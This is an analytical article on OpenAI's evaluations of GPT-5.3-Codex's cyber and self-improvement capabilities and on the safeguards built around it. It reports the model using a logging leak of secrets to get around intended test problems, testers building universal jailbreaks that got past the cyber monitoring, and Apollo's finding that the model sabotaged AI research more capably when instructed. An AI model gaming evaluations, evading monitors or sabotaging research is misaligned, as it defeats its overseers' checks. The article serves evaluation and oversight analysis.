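OpenAI measures consistency with CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real security flaws in web applications such as online shops and content management systems. OpenAI told the model its general goal but didn't identify the flaw, and the model had to work from outside the application, without the source code. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges because it had technical trouble moving the benchmark to its own systems. The model had three attempts at each challenge.

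GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 90% of its attempts and GPT-5.2-Codex in 87%, a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts (34 × 3). Each score has a standard error of roughly 3 points even if we treat all the attempts as independent, so the test doesn't show that the newer model was more consistent.

The small difference may still have mattered for the rating. In December, OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, and wrote that even occasional mistakes are incompatible with large-scale operations. Failed attempts take up an attacker's time and can alert the defenders. But an attacker targeting 100 similar sites would fail at 10 with the newer model and 13 with the older one, which is a minor difference. If OpenAI used the same passing score in both months, it must lie between 87% and 90%, and a second run of the test could have put either model on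 the other side of it.

CVE-Bench also covers only web applications. OpenAI notes that flaws in these usually matter less to an attacker than flaws in an operating system.

### The Cyber Range

The Cyber Range, which OpenAI built, tests whether a model can carry out a whole cyber operation. In each scenario, the model has a goal in a simulated computer network and must make a plan, find weaknesses and combine them to reach that goal. OpenAI gave each model 16 attempts at a scenario and counted the scenario as passed if at least one succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios (80%), and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 (53%).

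This is a lenient standard. A model that succeeds in only 10% of its attempts at a scenario will still probably pass it:

1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81, or 81%

The 80% score is therefore the share of scenarios the model completed at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

OpenAI had added four scenarios since December, so the older models' scores look worse than they did then. The table lists the old and new scenarios separately.

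| Model | Passed, 11 older scenarios | Passed, 4 new scenarios | Score in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | Not run | 47% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 | 80% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before it answers, scored 47%. That equals 7 out of 15, so OpenAI seems to have counted the four scenarios the model didn't attempt as failures. The model passed 64% of the 11 scenarios it did attempt, which is the score OpenAI had published in December. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 91% of the same 11.

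GPT-5.3-Codex passed only one more of those older scenarios than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from November. The two GPT-5.2 models had done worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so part of the apparent jump in February just made up for that drop.

The result for one scenario, Leaked Token, is unfair to GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.2-Codex passed it in December by a route that OpenAI hadn't intended. OpenAI then closed that route, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed the repaired version, but the February results still include the older model's pass. Without this scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex leads GPT-5.2-Codex by 12 passes to 7 on the remaining 14. In its commentary, OpenAI credits the Leaked Token pass to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, probably by mistake, because its tables from both months list that model as failing.

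In all, GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex failed, and failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex passed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time, so the count alone is modest evidence of progress.

OpenAI's description of the individual attempts is stronger evidence. In one new scenario, the model had to realize without any hint that a server was running altered software and work out how that software behaved. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI supplied some of the technical details. Another scenario required the model to keep an operation going over an unreliable connection, with a lot of waiting and guessing, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to do this dependably. OpenAI designed a third scenario around a flaw from 2025 that the model was supposed to look up on the web, but GPT-5.3-Codex found the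 flaw with web access turned off.

In two scenarios, a logging service in OpenAI's test setup mistakenly exposed secret information, and GPT-5.3-Codex used it to get around the intended problem. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model solved one scenario in the intended way and failed the other.

The range doesn't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex met the definition of High, because that definition refers to reasonably well-defended targets and OpenAI acknowledges that its simulated networks aren't well defended. They have little of the monitoring that might stop an attack on a real company, and less of the clutter that would hide a weak point. GPT-5.3-Codex failed three scenarios, two of which involve evading defenses or manipulating the network's own infrastructure. This suggests that it would have had more trouble with a defended target.

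### Irregular's mixed results

OpenAI also had Irregular test a nearly final version of the model. Each of Irregular's challenges has a hidden flag, and the model gets up to 1,000 turns to find it. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in the Codex command-line program and reran two older models in its own harness for comparison.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
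| Simulated attacks on networks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than GPT-5.2-Codex on networks and about the same in the other categories. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI never rated High, equaled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in every category, but it did the worst of the four models on OpenAI's own cyber range.

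The change of harness makes these results hard to interpret. GPT-5.3-Codex tended to stop early in Codex, and it might have scored higher or lower in Irregular's own harness. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 79% on network attacks in December, when Irregular ran it through OpenAI's API, and 11 points lower in the rerun. Irregular may also have used a different selection of challenges in December, so the two figures give only a rough idea of how much the setup matters. Most of the gaps in the table are smaller than 11 points.

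Irregular's harder test, CyScenarioBench, has the model plan and carry out an operation with many stages, choosing between alternatives, respecting constraints and recovering when something goes wrong. Neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor GPT-5.2-Codex solved any of the challenges. This is the clearest sign that GPT-5.3-Codex was still well short of automating difficult operations in February, though a score of zero doesn't show how close it came.

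Experts at the US body CAISI had more success using the model to look for real security flaws over tens of millions of tokens. They could choose the software and check what the model found. A model can be very useful to an expert in this way and still be unable to complete a complicated attack alone.

### Rerouting to GPT-5.2

The High rating required safeguards, including two-stage monitoring of requests and answers. A fast classifier picks out text about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then rates how risky it is. If the risk seems high, the system can send the request to GPT-5.2, so some customers got that model instead of GPT-5.3-Codex.

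The user then gets a weaker coding agent, which scored 15 points lower on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety*, its page for Codex users, that it expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, but it gave no number. The early checks applied to accounts, so a flag could also affect a user's ordinary work. OpenAI planned to check individual requests in most cases later. At first, only a test version of the command-line program showed a notice when rerouting had happened. OpenAI promised the notice for the other Codex products within days, but until then their users might not have realized they had been switched.

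False alarms were likely because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. If the shop's programmer asked Codex to check whether the login page could withstand automated password guessing, the request might look like preparation for an attack. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult examples that cybersecurity experts had labeled.

| Text checked | Share of risky examples it caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
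|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

At those rates, a set with 100 risky requests would produce about 210 flags, 78 of them correct and 132 false alarms. Ordinary requests are easier to judge than these examples, so everyday accuracy should be better. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to miss fewer dangerous requests.

Users who lost access could get it back by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber program. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and to leave out the riskiest details on subjects with legitimate uses. The company could warn, restrict or ban accounts, and it offered $10 million in API credits for defensive work.

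Sending risky requests to GPT-5.2 makes sense if it is less dangerous than GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.2 Thinking passed three fewer of the 11 older scenarios on OpenAI's own cyber range, but it was at least as capable in Irregular's tests. The switch may still help because GPT-5.2 Thinking followed OpenAI's cybersecurity rules slightly more often in the company's tests.

Determined testers could get past the monitoring. In one exercise, hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get prohibited answers to many different requests. They found six that worked on all the sample requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours that succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests when testers could try each request up to 200 times. OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable because jailbreaks take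 effort to find and it can still detect and ban the people who use them.

### A dispute over the rating's consequences

Five days after the launch, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law, SB 53. The law requires large AI companies to publish safety policies and follow them. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that a High cybersecurity rating also required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

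OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if the model can also work independently over long periods, which it calls long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous, and it included a clarification in the system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

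OpenAI's argument about autonomy is hard to check because it rested on expert judgment and on substitute tests such as Terminal-Bench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had just beaten all of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI's examples of software built over days make it harder to be confident that the model couldn't pursue a hidden goal of its own for that long, though they don't prove that it could. The California Attorney General's office declined to tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

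### Whether the model helped create itself

In the launch announcement, OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". This claim is about work that early versions did while the company was still training and preparing the later ones. Besides the analysis of session logs from alpha testing, OpenAI lists these jobs:

| Stage | What Codex did |
|---|---|
| Training | Monitored the training run, helped debug it and tracked patterns as it progressed |
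| Studying the model | Analyzed the quality of its interactions, suggested fixes and built programs for comparing its behavior with that of earlier models |
| Preparing the harness | Helped adapt the harness to the new model and find bugs in the text it sends to the model |
| Alpha testing | Worked with a data scientist on new data pipelines and charts, and summarized thousands of data points in under three minutes |
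| Launch | Adjusted the number of processors in use as traffic rose and fell |

OpenAI often says its teams used "Codex" without naming the model, so earlier models may have done some of this work. It reports a "powerful acceleration" of its research, engineering and product teams but gives no figures, such as the hours saved or how much longer the work would have taken without the model.

News headlines soon turned the claim into "Codex built itself". Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called that an overstatement, noting that other software companies already use AI for similar jobs, such as managing releases, debugging and handling test results. The objection is fair, because nothing on OpenAI's list involves the model choosing its own training method, deciding what it should learn or running the project, all of which people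 did, using the model as a tool.

OpenAI's own word, "instrumental", is easier to defend, but it still implies that the model made an important difference. The list shows that the model was useful at many points. To show that it made an important difference, OpenAI would have to compare the project with a similar one that used an older model or no model.

### The tests of AI research

OpenAI used two internal tests to decide that GPT-5.3-Codex was below High in AI self-improvement. Monorepo-Bench works much like SWE-Bench Pro, but the model has to reproduce changes to a large private code repository. GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking.

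OpenAI-Proof Q&A tests whether a model can diagnose 20 real problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, such as a training run with strange measurements or a new version that was unexpectedly slow or inaccurate. The model gets the code and the run records and has to explain the cause. GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2-Codex, but each problem is worth 5 points, so the difference could come from a single problem.

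These results seem to conflict with the announcement's claim that the new model was very helpful in its own development, since it did no better than its predecessor on tests of AI research ability.

One reason is that helping with a job takes less ability than doing it alone. In OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the model must find the cause without help. At work, an engineer might already suspect the data loader, the part of the system that feeds in training examples, and ask Codex to plot the loader's speed over the past week. The chart could save the engineer an hour even if the model couldn't have solved the problem alone. The engineer can also discard a bad answer that the test would count as a failure.

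The jobs also differ in difficulty. Watching a training run, building charts and searching logs take a lot of time but rarely require a new idea. OpenAI-Proof Q&A contains only problems that delayed a whole team. If the model cut an engineer's routine monitoring from 10 hours a week to 4, the engineer would save 6 hours, or 15% of a 40-hour week, even if the model's score on the hardest problems stayed the same.

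OpenAI also doesn't say in the announcement that GPT-5.3-Codex did these tasks better than GPT-5.2-Codex would have. The older model might have done most of them equally well, and the change could have been in how OpenAI's staff worked. The company says many of them described their jobs as fundamentally different from two months earlier, and GPT-5.2-Codex was its newest coding model for most of that time.

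So the test results and the list of jobs can both be accurate. The decision to rule out High is less well supported, because the framework defines High by the model's effect on OpenAI's researchers, and both tests measure only what the model can do alone. A better test would time researchers on similar projects with and without the model, and compare the gain with what a good human assistant would provide. OpenAI's claims of acceleration concern this effect but include no numbers, so they can't show that the model reached High either.

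OpenAI also reported fewer tests than it had for GPT-5.2-Codex. It had used four for that model, but left out two of them for GPT-5.3-Codex: one in which models reproduce published AI research from scratch and one with data science competitions. GPT-5.2-Codex had set a record among OpenAI's models on the research reproduction test, so a further rise would have been informative.

No outside organization checked the self-improvement tests. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that the later GPT-5.5 also had no external evaluators for self-improvement, the only tracked category without them. Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception, evaluated a related danger and found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when instructed to, although the model rarely deceived people of its own accord.

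### Cyber ranges since February

AISI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In results published in April 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex never finished the attack and ranked below Claude Opus 4.6, which came second with an average of 16 steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts.

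Later models also scored higher on CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has strong security controls, and AISI didn't plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models took control of the protected part of the network in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

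| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) gives the run counts in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, and also reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.3-Codex needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass a scenario on OpenAI's range. The Astra models succeeded every time on a network with far better defenses. To do so, they carried out original security research, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

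The results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the level above High. OpenAI defines Critical in cybersecurity partly as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. It had rated earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

AISI ran the models with their safeguards turned off, so members of the public would not get the same performance. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the range was easier than a well-run company network. Its computers had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack, and AISI had to disable one of Windows' built-in defenses for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models better initial access than AISI intended.
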